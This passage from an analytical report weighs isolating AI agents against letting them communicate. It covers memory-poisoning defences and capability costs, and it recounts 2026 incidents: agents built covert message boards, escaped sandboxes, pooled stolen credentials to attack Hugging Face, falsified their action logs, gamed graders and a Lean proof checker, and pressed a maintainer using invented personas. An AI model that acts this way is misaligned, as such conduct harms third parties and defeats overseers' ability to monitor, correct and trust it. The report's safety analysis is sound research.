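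Read-only memory suits information that changes slowly. Lin and colleagues describe a system in which people check proposed memories and then freeze them. The furniture company could give all ten agents a frozen page about its database, and an agent that misread a test result could not add its mistake to the page. But if the database changed, every agent would get the same outdated advice until a person corrected the page.

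Reviewing notes preserves more of the benefit. In the strictest system that Torres and colleagues tested, one model scores each proposed memory on seven points, including its source and its potential to change the agent's behaviour. A second model looks for signs that the text has manipulated the first, and another check screens memories when the agent retrieves them. The system cut the attack's success rate from an average of about 60% to below 12% with three of the four models, and to 20% with the small Llama 3.1 8B. The agents usually became only slightly less useful.

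Those attackers did not know about the defence, and review looks weaker against attackers who do. Pulipaka and colleagues reduced the share of poison that Kimi K2.6 stored from 95% to 6% by improving its instructions, but a new attack designed to get past those instructions raised it to 65%. Reviewers also struggle with notes that an agent wrote itself. In tests by Das and colleagues, an AI auditor reduced the spread of harmful goals from 71% to 34%, which was still three times the rate after removing the memory tool.

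The best support for expiry dates comes from the drift experiments, where a memory limited to recent items did not become less safe as the history grew. Expiry works less well if an agent can renew a bad note by copying it. To prevent that, the system would have to record where every note came from and give each copy or summary the date of its oldest source.

### Deleting memory without losing the evidence

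Thorough deletion can remove far more than the bad note. Lin and colleagues report a test of a system that deletes every memory derived from a deleted source. When the system wrote memories by summarizing whole sessions, forgetting 1% of the conversation erased 73% of the memories, and the agent's score on questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8 out of 100. When it summarized four turns at a time, the same deletion erased 3.8% of the memories, and the score fell from 31.8 to 30.7. Cleaning up after an attack therefore removes much less of the agent's memory when its notes are small and traceable.

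Deletion can also destroy evidence. Suppose the furniture company finds a false note about its payments server and wipes the memory store. It may then be unable to tell which session wrote the note, which agents read it, and what they changed as a result.

The company can avoid this by keeping the logs that people read separate from the memory that agents use. Instances can't communicate through a log that no agent can read, so the company could wipe its agents' memories every night and still keep a full history. The memory service AWS describes marks outdated records as invalid instead of deleting them, so investigators can recover the sequence of changes. Developers can add cryptographic signatures that reveal whether anyone has altered a record. In the scheme Lin and colleagues propose, restoring an earlier version of the agents' memory leaves the audit history in place.

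Logs may contain passwords or personal information, and a user's deletion request may have to cover them too. Developers also have to keep agents from reading the logs. If the login agent can open the folder where the company stores its logs, it can read what the nightly wipe was supposed to remove.

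## Measurements of what isolation costs in capability

Closing channels and wiping memory also remove information that agents could have used. The resulting loss in capability depends heavily on the task, and the best-known comparison probably overstates it.

### A search for software flaws

In August 2026, Anthropic compared two ways of searching open-source software for security flaws. In one, each agent worked alone on a section of code that Anthropic assigned. In the other, 45 agents searched 15 projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, but they all shared a forum. These agents chose where to look and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each flaw was real and new.

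The Claude Mythos Preview agents with a forum found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the word fragments that models generate), or about 100,000 tokens per flaw. The independent agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, or about 310,000 per flaw.

But the two groups also searched different places. The independent agents had instructions to look in each project's core directories, while about half of the flaws the other group found were outside them. When Anthropic counted only the flaws in the core directories, the two methods cost roughly the same per flaw. A developer could let isolated agents search the other directories too, so the wider search isn't a benefit of communication itself. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that this comparison leaves the efficiency gain from communication unclear.

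The agents with a forum missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. A company that wants to find as many flaws as possible therefore has a reason to use both methods.

The forum let agents specialize in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic expects this to beat uncoordinated search in future. A forum can also keep agents from all searching the same place, though assigning each agent a section does this without letting them communicate.

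### Agents that share a workspace without knowing it

In a search for flaws, one agent's mistake doesn't spoil another's work. Isolation reduces capability more when agents act on the same thing. In the earlier job-queue experiment, where the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests, the agents' programs each requested a place 30 times a second. At that rate, one program would make 2.4 million requests in 22 hours, so a few agents are enough to overload the system.

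Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and how cooperative the model is. Limiting how often each agent can make requests would probably also work, and it wouldn't require the agents to talk to each other.

The three agents told to translate the same program into different languages did more deliberate damage. Each soon assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose. One agent running on Opus 4.6 planned to make its Rust version identify itself as the TypeScript version so a rival's monitoring script would leave it alone.

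Anthropic ran 120 of these conflicts for each model. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, often after the agents explained their conflicting orders to one another, removed their malicious code and asked for a person to step in. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled.

This suggests that communication can end such conflicts, but Anthropic did not run a version with an open channel from the start. Agents on every model could leave notes in files, so the differences in outcome came from the models. Communication also led to some questionable bargains. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losing agents abandoned their own users' instructions.

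Complete isolation would have prevented the conflict as well. If each agent had translated its own copy, a person could have chosen among three finished programs. The agents came into conflict because they shared a machine and had not been told about one another.

In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured how much this kind of ignorance reduces agents' performance. They gave pairs of coding agents separate requests about the same code. For example, one request might be to make a sorting function ignore capitalization, and the other to add an option for descending order. Each agent changed its own copy, and software then tried to merge the copies. A run succeeded only if the merged program satisfied both requests.

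Some pairs of requests clashed, because both required changes to the same lines. Others were complementary, such as when one agent wrote a function that the other's code had to call. The results for Claude Opus 4.8 were:

| Arrangement | Success, clashing requests | Success, complementary requests | Tokens compared with one agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 1 |
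| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.1–1.2 times |
| Two agents, each told that the other exists | 26% | 60% | 1.1–1.2 times |
| Two agents that can exchange messages | 20% | 63% | 1.4 times |
| Two agents working one after the other | 54% | 77% | 1.1–1.2 times |

The agents performed much worse when they worked separately, and giving them a message channel recovered little of the loss. They mostly wrote about the right things, but they read messages too late, or agreed on a design and then each left the merging to the other.

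When Mediratta and colleagues also gave each agent the other's request and told it to solve both problems, success rose from 20% to 56% on clashing requests and from 63% to 83% on complementary ones. So a good part of the problem may be that agents don't know what the others have been asked to do. A developer can supply that information without a channel between the agents, though nobody tested it in that form.

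Working in turn recovered most of the loss for about the same number of tokens as working separately. Information flows only forwards, from the first agent's finished code to the second agent. The drawback is that ten agents in sequence take about ten times as long as ten working at once. The furniture company could use this method only for agents whose tasks affect the same files.

Knowing about a partner from the start may not be enough either. In *CooperBench* (2026), an earlier test with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two cooperating agents succeeded on only 25% of tasks, around 50% below the success rate of one agent that built both features.

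### Open channels that add little

In Anthropic's game-building experiment, groups of agents had 12 hours, a forum and a shared code repository. As the groups grew from 10 to 80 agents, a smaller share of their proposed changes was merged into the game. With 80 agents, those on Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes and those on Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but they merged few. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

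Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this mainly because each agent kept to its own files. These agents largely isolated themselves even though they had a forum. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged most of their changes while also working on one another's files. The games were bad in every case, and assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference.

Agents can also fail to pass on the facts that matter. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

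Isolating these agents would not have helped, because none of them had enough information alone. Putting all the facts into one context is a better remedy, provided that they fit and one agent is allowed to see them all.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, ran a similar test with five agents and four options, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small and old model. One agent with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens. Agents that each had part of the evidence were right 18.2% of the time after a debate that used 23,604 tokens, and 7.7% of the time when they voted without talking, both below the 25% expected from guessing.

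The debate apparently helped for reasons other than the facts the agents exchanged. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaced the agents' messages with ones about unrelated questions, the score rose to 24.8%. All five agents mentioned all of their private facts in only 6% of cases.

### One agent, independent agents and teams

The best-known figure in favour of teams comes from Anthropic's research assistant, in which a lead agent divides a question among subagents that search in parallel. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reported that a Claude Opus 4 lead with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on the company's internal tests. Such a system uses about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent*. Anthropic also found that token use explained 80% of the variation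 in performance in one evaluation, so much of the gain may come from using more tokens.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with several kinds of team, giving each the same overall budget to separate the effect of structure from that of budget. The study tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one kind of team, the agents worked independently and could not communicate, and the software simply joined their answers together. In the other teams, agents debated, reported to a coordinator, or did both.

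| Task | One agent | Independent agents | Best team that communicated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 66% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Planning in a game | 57% | 17% | 35% |

In financial analysis, independent agents achieved about 70% of the gain without exchanging messages. The work is easy to divide, since one agent can read company filings while another reads the news. In game planning, each step depends on the one before, so the work can't be split up this way. Teams on this task used much of their budget on needless jobs, such as having one agent check an inventory that all the agents could already see.

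Communication used many tokens. Teams with a coordinator had about a third as many successes per token as a single agent, and independent agents had about 60% as many. Adding agents also tended to help less on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This was the most robust of the statistical findings. As models improve, more tasks should pass that 45% mark.

Kim and colleagues also report in their summary that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a coordinator. This amplification measure is an estimate of extra work based on the agents' logs, and it had no significant effect of its own on success. Failure rates differed less, averaging 63% for independent agents and 53% for single agents, a ratio of about 1.2. Some of that difference comes from joining the independent agents' answers without comparing them, which is a poor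 way to use independent work.

Other comparisons also favour the single agent. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares one agent with five kinds of team on questions that require several facts in succession. With equal numbers of reasoning tokens, the single agent did as well as the teams or better, unless it had trouble using its context. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team of planner, worker and critic only tied with a single agent, even though the team had two to three times the computing budget.

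### Small teams, kept apart

The strongest evidence against isolation comes from long searches in which software can score every attempt. Park and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 25 unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the agents had to work out. Teams of five that shared files and a log solved 8.0% of games, while the best of five independent agents solved 2.2%. Matching the team took 33 independent agents and 4.9 times as many tokens.

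If five independent agents each have a 1% chance of success, at least one succeeds 4.9% of the time, but extra agents add almost nothing when each agent's chance is close to zero. In one game, none of 64 agents working alone succeeded, while teams of five succeeded 65% of the time. The teams' overall advantage came from only four games, though, and independent agents were ahead until each agent had used about 400,000 tokens. On a set of command-line tasks without reliable feedback on partial solutions, two communicating agents did no better than two independent ones.

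A developer can partly isolate agents by splitting them into separate teams. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, divided 100 agents into ten teams of ten. Each team had its own forum and no contact with the others, and software kept the best result. The agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, and worked for 12 hours on tasks such as speeding up programs and writing formal proofs. The ten teams beat 100 independent agents on 10 of 12 tasks. They also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried one.

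Their explanation uses a simple model. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N independent attempts is on average

μ + σ · a(N),

where a(N) is the expected highest value among N draws from a standard normal distribution. It grows slowly, from 1.54 for ten draws to 2.51 for a hundred.

On one machine-learning task, single agents averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The model therefore predicts

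- 100 independent agents: 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 ≈ 82
- ten teams of ten: 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 ≈ 92.

The measured advantage was slightly larger than this. A team of 100 makes only one attempt, so its expected score is the mean for teams of that size, and that mean fell on all four tasks as teams grew from 64 to 100. Wang and colleagues think agents in large teams copy one another until they all pursue the same solution. However, they ran few teams of that size, and the forum's index didn't list every post, which may have lowered the large teams' performance.

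Teams with a manager performed worse on all three tasks with reported results. The workers could communicate only through the manager and often had to wait for it. On the task of locating a source of groundwater pollution, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, below the average of 76.5 for teams without a manager. One-way flow through a coordinator may therefore reduce performance more than it appears to.

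Small teams also limit the spread of cheating. In the earlier model of 100 agents that each have a 1% chance of finding a cheat, sharing within groups of ten led to 9 cheaters on average instead of 60. But isolation doesn't make the chosen result any more trustworthy if the cheat earns the highest score and the developer keeps only the top-scoring result. The cheat is then chosen whenever any agent finds it, which happens 63% of the time however the agents are grouped.

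### The cost by type of task

Isolation reduces capability very little when the work divides into parts that don't affect one another. The furniture company could have ten agents each check a different part of its code for flaws, and the agents would lose little beyond the chance to share tools. The same is true when one agent can do the whole job, since a team would mostly add expense.

Isolation greatly reduces capability when agents change the same code or draw on the same limited resource. For the checkout and login agents, handing over finished work in turn seems a better remedy than a chat channel. Isolation also reduces capability in long, difficult searches for a better solution with a reliable score, such as making the shop's search page as fast as possible. In those cases, small separate teams would keep most of the benefit of sharing.

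Independent attempts often do better than communicating agents on questions of judgement. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies and found that systems of communicating agents scored on average 4.2 percentage points below alternatives such as a vote among independent answers or a single agent with a comparable budget. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this average probably understates what communicating agents can do.

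In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own test on exam questions, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B were right 56.7% of the time after debating, about the same as a vote among independent answers. But the debaters unanimously chose a wrong answer on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. Debate removed much of the disagreement that a person could use to decide which answers to check.

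A small calculation shows when discussion lowers accuracy. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. If a share p of the agents is right, that share changes by

(1 − p)a − pb,

which moves it towards a/(a + b). With a at 30% and b at 10%, the share moves towards 75%. A group that starts at 60% improves, and one that starts at 90% gets worse. Real agents respond to how many of their peers agree, so the probabilities won't stay constant, but the example shows why discussion can hurt agents that were already good at a task.

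If the furniture company wants five opinions on whether a change to the payments code is safe, it should therefore collect them before the reviewers see one another's answers. The reviewers should preferably be different models, since copies of one model share some mistakes.

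## Incidents in which isolated agents found ways to communicate

Comparisons between isolated agents and teams assume that the isolated agents work alone. In 2026, agents in at least three test environments passed information to one another although their tasks called for separate work. OpenAI ran two of these environments, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one.

### How a package repository became a message board

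OpenAI ran each agent in its own container, a closed-off workspace on a server, and blocked internet access for many tasks. But agents that write software often need to install packages of ready-made code. OpenAI used a product called Artifactory to supply these from a repository on its own network. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, many of the containers logged in to the repository with the same credential.

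Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) note in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that even an ordinary installation left a trace other agents could see. One agent could therefore see what another had changed, so Rushby's theorem could not guarantee isolation even before any agent tried to communicate.

The earliest file OpenAI knows an agent wrote to the repository dates from April 20. On May 8, an agent in training needed files it could not access for a spreadsheet task. It tried to reach the internet through the repository, failed, and happened to leave a file behind. On May 12, another agent needed a missing protein database. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

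The next day, other agents probing the repository found notes like this and began to leave their own. They now had a shared scratchpad, which they could use without breaking into anything because the shared credential already let them read and write. In the 1985 guideline's terms, this was a storage channel, the kind Lipner thought designers could close easily.

The agents soon used it for more than requests. By May 26 they had reached the internet through a flaw in the repository, partly by using information from the board. In late June, agents gained administrator control of the repository while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. Their activity overloaded the repository, which failed on July 4. Staff had noticed some of this activity in May and June but had not stopped it. OpenAI then took the repository offline, replaced it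 with a clean copy on July 6 and withdrew the shared credential from new runs.

The agents lost every message on the board. OpenAI restarted its tests on July 7, and the earliest agents that Wijk and colleagues studied began at about 21:00. According to OpenAI's log, an agent posted the first message on a new board at 16:01 the next day, about 19 hours later. The agents no longer needed the old credential, because the minimal permissions for installing packages were enough.

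OpenAI removed the messages and one weakness, and the agents communicated again anyway, which is the closest the case comes to an experiment. But OpenAI had trained the main model during the weeks when the earlier board was in use. Replacing the repository deleted the notes, but it couldn't undo anything the model had already learned in training.

### What the agents achieved together

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI working with the contents of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. Between July 8 and July 13, roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, nearly 60 each. About 90% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

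The transcripts were often millions of tokens long, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. That model had taken part in the incident, and they warn that its analysis contained errors and may have been too charitable to the agents. The figure of 1,200 comes from a simple text search, but the number of agents that attacked Hugging Face and all the findings about the agents' motives depend on the model's judgement.

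Six hours after the first message on the main board, 76 agents had posted nearly 2,000 messages. The agents often seemed to understand notes that would have meant little to a person. Wijk and colleagues suggest that instances of the same model, working on similar tasks, already shared the missing context. This supports the earlier point that a channel's bit rate understates how much copies can tell each other.

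The copies also came up with the same ideas independently. When the board grew too crowded, one agent set up a personal mailbox where others could leave replies, but no agent used it. Five hours later, another agent apparently came up with the same system without having seen the first, and the practice spread.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any ExploitGym task without solving it. But their instructions allowed only one method, and they had read the paper describing the test, so they expected a grader to read their transcripts and disqualify them. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool this grader. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have passed immediately.

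An agent working alone would have had the same instructions and might have formed the same belief. The board made the belief more harmful, because agents organized large projects around it. They warned newcomers not to look at the answer to their own task, in case the grader found it in their transcripts. Sharing may therefore have delayed the simplest form of cheating, though Wijk and colleagues did not closely examine what agents submitted.

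The agent that started the main board had a limited budget. When a new agent appeared with the same task and a much larger budget, the first agent sent it a file of notes and unfinished projects. The new agent became a coordinator, and while it was active it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues chose at random, 9 had received work that traced back to the coordinator.

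The clearest example of something a lone agent could not have done is learning about the grader. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it never sees what the grader does. Some agents left behind programs that reported to the board after the agents had stopped, and one of these programs revealed the beginning of the command that started the grader. No agent, however capable, could learn this way alone, because it would have stopped running before the report was posted.

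Agents also ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk. One volunteered to try to force a restart of its container and never posted again, and other agents then warned the board not to repeat the test. Some agents looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. An agent has little reason to run a test it may not survive unless it belongs to a group that can still use the result.

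Other achievements are harder to credit to the group. The agents built easier versions of the programs they were supposed to attack, though they never got the test to use them. They also developed tools to falsify the record of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contain falsified entries, all of which looked like small trials. Wijk and colleagues believe that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached these milestones, but they say it is hard to be sure without further experiments.

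Much of the coordination achieved nothing. The agents tried to predict when their containers would restart, but they mistook a handful of coincidences for patterns and were wrong. They had rules for reserving shared resources and vetoing one another's plans, but one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before taking a risky step. By July 13 they had still not found a general way to cheat the grader they imagined.

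### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents hoped that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had records of earlier ExploitGym runs that might reveal how the grader worked. On July 10, one agent found 14 users' credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next morning it found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose internal files. A second agent reproduced the method and posted it, and that afternoon a third agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server.

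Roughly 700 agents took part in the attack. According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to one worker to administrator-level access on several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

This is the pooling of discoveries and credentials that isolation is meant to prevent. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. That is close to the 94% of Vaid's agents that cheated after seeing an accepted cheat. But Vaid also measured agents that had not seen one, whereas nobody knows how many of these 533 would have attacked Hugging Face if they had found the credentials on their own.

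GPT-5.6 Sol classified the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, based on their reasoning and allowing more than one motive for each. It found that 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. Most apparently joined because they thought it would help them pass. They got the idea and the means from the board, and sometimes an excuse. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

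Agents occasionally used the board to restrain one another too. One agent wanted to email a researcher from a compromised account to ask for access to a dataset, but asked the others for consent first. Another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it.

No agent told a person what was happening, and only three to six considered it. Some of these few wrote that reporting wasn't their task, and others that they saw no way to reach anyone. Drexler's critics had predicted that copies of one system would not report one another, but loyalty was not among the main reasons these agents gave for not reporting.

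Real isolation would probably have made the attack much smaller, since the agent that found the credentials could not have passed them to hundreds of others. But it might not have stopped the first break-in. The agent with the spreadsheet task tried to reach the internet before the board existed. On July 9, two agents separately took control of the machine outside their containers, and one of them then reached the internet. OpenAI also attributes the main chain of steps in the intrusion to a single instance. An agent that can do this much alone needs its own containment, whether or not it can communicate with others.

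### Why the agents communicated

No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, in OpenAI's tests. These tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. If agents discussed n tasks in all, 0.93n came from the 198 unsolved ones and 0.07n from the other 700. An unsolved task was therefore

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as a solved one.

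This fits Hu and colleagues' formula for how a trick spreads, under which cheating spreads most easily where honest work rarely passes. A simpler explanation is that an agent stops once it solves its task and submits the answer, so agents that can't solve theirs keep looking and have more time to find the board.

Agents with a higher reasoning-effort setting were also more likely to take part, probably because they searched for longer. OpenAI had let some of them reason far more than its customers can pay for, to measure the most the models could do. Harder tasks also kept agents searching for longer, so the effects of difficulty and effort are hard to separate.

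Training seems to have made the agents more likely to think of using a message board. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool left notes in shared infrastructure, often as a memory aid or to test how something worked. Other agents found the notes, inferred that they were not alone, and began to collaborate, and training then reinforced this behaviour.

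OpenAI reviewed one of the main model's training runs and found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the habit grew out of training with the official tool. This is plausible, but OpenAI inferred it afterwards from the agents' written reasoning and reports no comparison with a model trained without the tool.

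The number of agents matters as well. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them, and it takes only one to start a board that the rest can find. Suppose that each of 20,000 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting one. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^20,000 ≈ 86%.

Separation that works for 9,999 agents out of 10,000 would therefore probably still fail. The real chance of an agent starting a board may have been higher, because agents had started another, less popular one on the repository about five hours before the main one.

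Most of the agents never joined the board. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, the 1,200 participants were 6% of them. If the tasks were spread evenly, about 4,400 of the 20,000 had a task that no model had solved, so most of those agents did not join either.

### A German wiki and other public sites

While some OpenAI agents were leaving notes in the repository, others were leaving them in public. On September 4, 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen reported that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had taken over a dormant German wiki for programmers. They found about 18,000 posts by agents that should only have been able to read web pages (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 472*).

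OpenAI's controls apparently relied on web pages not changing when they are read. The web should work that way, but Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that the wiki's software was more than 20 years old and did not properly separate reading from editing. An agent with read-only access could therefore alter a page that other agents could read.

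Agents made their first test edits to the wiki software's practice page on May 11 and began posting on the German wiki on May 24. A human moderator cleaned up the spam on June 2. From June 16, agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. They noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so they saved copies under names at the end of the alphabet. Activity stopped on June 22, apart from a short burst at the start of July.

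The agents seem to have been answering research questions under a time limit, and they left one another answers. Sharing answers made their scores unreliable, and if OpenAI was training these agents, it may have rewarded them for copying. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports that the agents also discussed how to get around OpenAI's restrictions and impersonate the wiki's moderators.

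The number of agents is uncertain. That article counts 3,700 names that agents gave themselves, while TechSpot reports that the researchers' published data contain 3,103 names and 14,666 edits. An agent can use several names, and two agents can use the same one. Unlike Wijk and colleagues, the researchers could see only the agents' posts, not their reasoning or what they did elsewhere, so they can't tell how many answers the wiki changed.

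It is also unclear how so many agents ended up on the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that training may have taught them to go there. If agents that used the wiki got better scores, training would make later instances more likely to try it, even in a fresh container with no notes. Closing channels between running instances would not prevent this, because the wiki's location would be stored in the weights.

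Similar agents may instead have found the wiki separately, as a focal point. The way the researchers found it gives this some support. They asked Kimi K3, another company's model, what kinds of site an agent with read-only access might be able to write to. When they asked for specific examples, Kimi K3 listed the German site's software second among wikis. Agents that considered the same question could have arrived at the same kind of site without any training on it, though this explains the choice of software better than the choice of one wiki among many.

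Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported on September 10 that volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including the wiki of a high-school chemistry class. Most finds consisted of a few posts, many lacked independent confirmation, and nobody had established whose agents were responsible for most of them. The original researchers had added 10 sites to their report, but OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

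According to Fortune (2026), the researchers believe that the agents on the newly found sites were a separate group from those that attacked Hugging Face. If so, two groups of OpenAI's agents began improvising message boards a day apart, one with a test edit on a wiki and the other with a note in the repository. This would make a common cause in training more likely than a peculiarity of the repository. OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models in the Hugging Face case had tended to create several kinds of unauthorized boards since at least May.

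### Mythos 5 agents at the UK AI Security Institute

Agents from another company did something similar in July, when AISI was testing seven models on simulated computer networks in 122 separate runs. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how one agent left public messages on GitHub, a website where developers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. The agent also left instructions for using accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. The law firm Steptoe notes that AISI's technical report calls the place where they did this a "message board", the term OpenAI and METR also use.

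AISI isolated its agents less strictly than OpenAI did. Each run had its own virtual machine, which kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, but AISI deliberately gave them open access to the internet. Agents in different runs could therefore communicate through any public site that accepted posts without breaking out of the sandbox, and none tried to break out.

AISI found 19 actions that went beyond the test's limits, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, although it was used in only 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so much of the harmful behaviour would have happened even if contact between runs had been prevented.

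The causes partly match those at OpenAI. Faulty instructions led some of the agents to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution. But others went beyond the limits even when they had everything they needed to solve it as intended, so impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI's training methods also can't be the only reason that agents leave notes for one another, since Anthropic trained Mythos 5.

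### How far these cases count as evidence

In all three environments, agents could write to a place that other agents could read:

| Environment | Intended limits | What the agents had in common | What they passed on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's security tests | No internet and no contact between agents | A package repository | Credentials, tools, assignments and warnings |
| OpenAI's web research tasks | Reading the web without posting | Old public wikis | Answers and ways around restrictions |
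| AISI's security tests | Separate runs, with open internet access | A public code-sharing site | Accounts, files and instructions |

These cases show that the environments did not isolate their agents, but they don't show that isolation is impossible. The furniture company's ten coding agents would probably install packages too, and the company could give each agent its own copy of the repository. None of the three cases tested that arrangement or depended on timing channels or secret codes, the hardest channels to rule out.

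The cases are much weaker evidence of how much harm isolation prevents, because none of them has a comparison group. Wijk and colleagues studied transcripts only from agents that had used the board, so the transcripts can't show why thousands of others didn't use it or what the participants would have done without it. OpenAI could measure the effect of isolation by running the same tests with a shared repository for half of the agents and separate ones for the rest.

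The known cases also came to light in different ways. OpenAI found the Hugging Face case through its monitoring, AISI noticed unusual traffic, and four outsiders found the wiki by searching for it. Willison quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks before the researchers published. The list is therefore probably incomplete, and it is weak evidence of how common such boards are.

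All three cases happened in training or evaluation, where developers had removed safeguards on purpose. In the security tests, OpenAI and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software from OpenAI's products cut this rate by a factor of more than 100. AISI sees no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

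OpenAI's figure covers attacks on infrastructure. The company gives no figure for leaving notes, which agents may see as harmless. Customers can also set an impossible task by accident, as OpenAI did with the spreadsheet, but they run fewer agents, which lowers the risk. If each agent has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a board, at least one of the furniture company's ten agents would do so about 0.1% of the time, compared with 86% for OpenAI's 20,000.

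## Evidence for open, monitored channels instead of isolation

OpenAI's agents had no permitted way to contact one another, so they built unmonitored message boards. Some observers conclude that developers should instead give agents official channels and monitor them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers did not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. Clark adds that once agents talk over a known channel, people can check it for deception and perhaps intervene.

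The proposal assumes that agents will use the channel that developers give them, and that somebody can read it quickly enough to act.

### A hundred agents and 71 conjectures

Google DeepMind gave agents such channels in a case study by Paglieri and colleagues, published in September 2026. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures, some simple and others unsolved, in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Each agent worked in its own environment but could post on a public board, send private messages, and read a shared library. The system automatically added to the library every proof that the grader accepted. The agents' instructions forbade cheating.

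In the first 57 minutes, the agents honestly solved 37 problems. Then an agent called prover-theta found a gap in the grader. Lean lets the writer of a proof change what a symbol means by defining local notation, and the grader did not block this. An agent could therefore make a conjecture trivially true without changing its wording, much as "2 + 3 = 6" becomes true if "6" means five. Within 27 minutes, the agents had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

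The cheat spread mainly through the library. Agents that went there to learn good technique found the fake proofs, worked out the trick and copied it into their own notes. The rules also favoured speed, because the first accepted proof locked a problem for everyone else. One agent decided that the threat in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff" after it saw cheats go unpunished.

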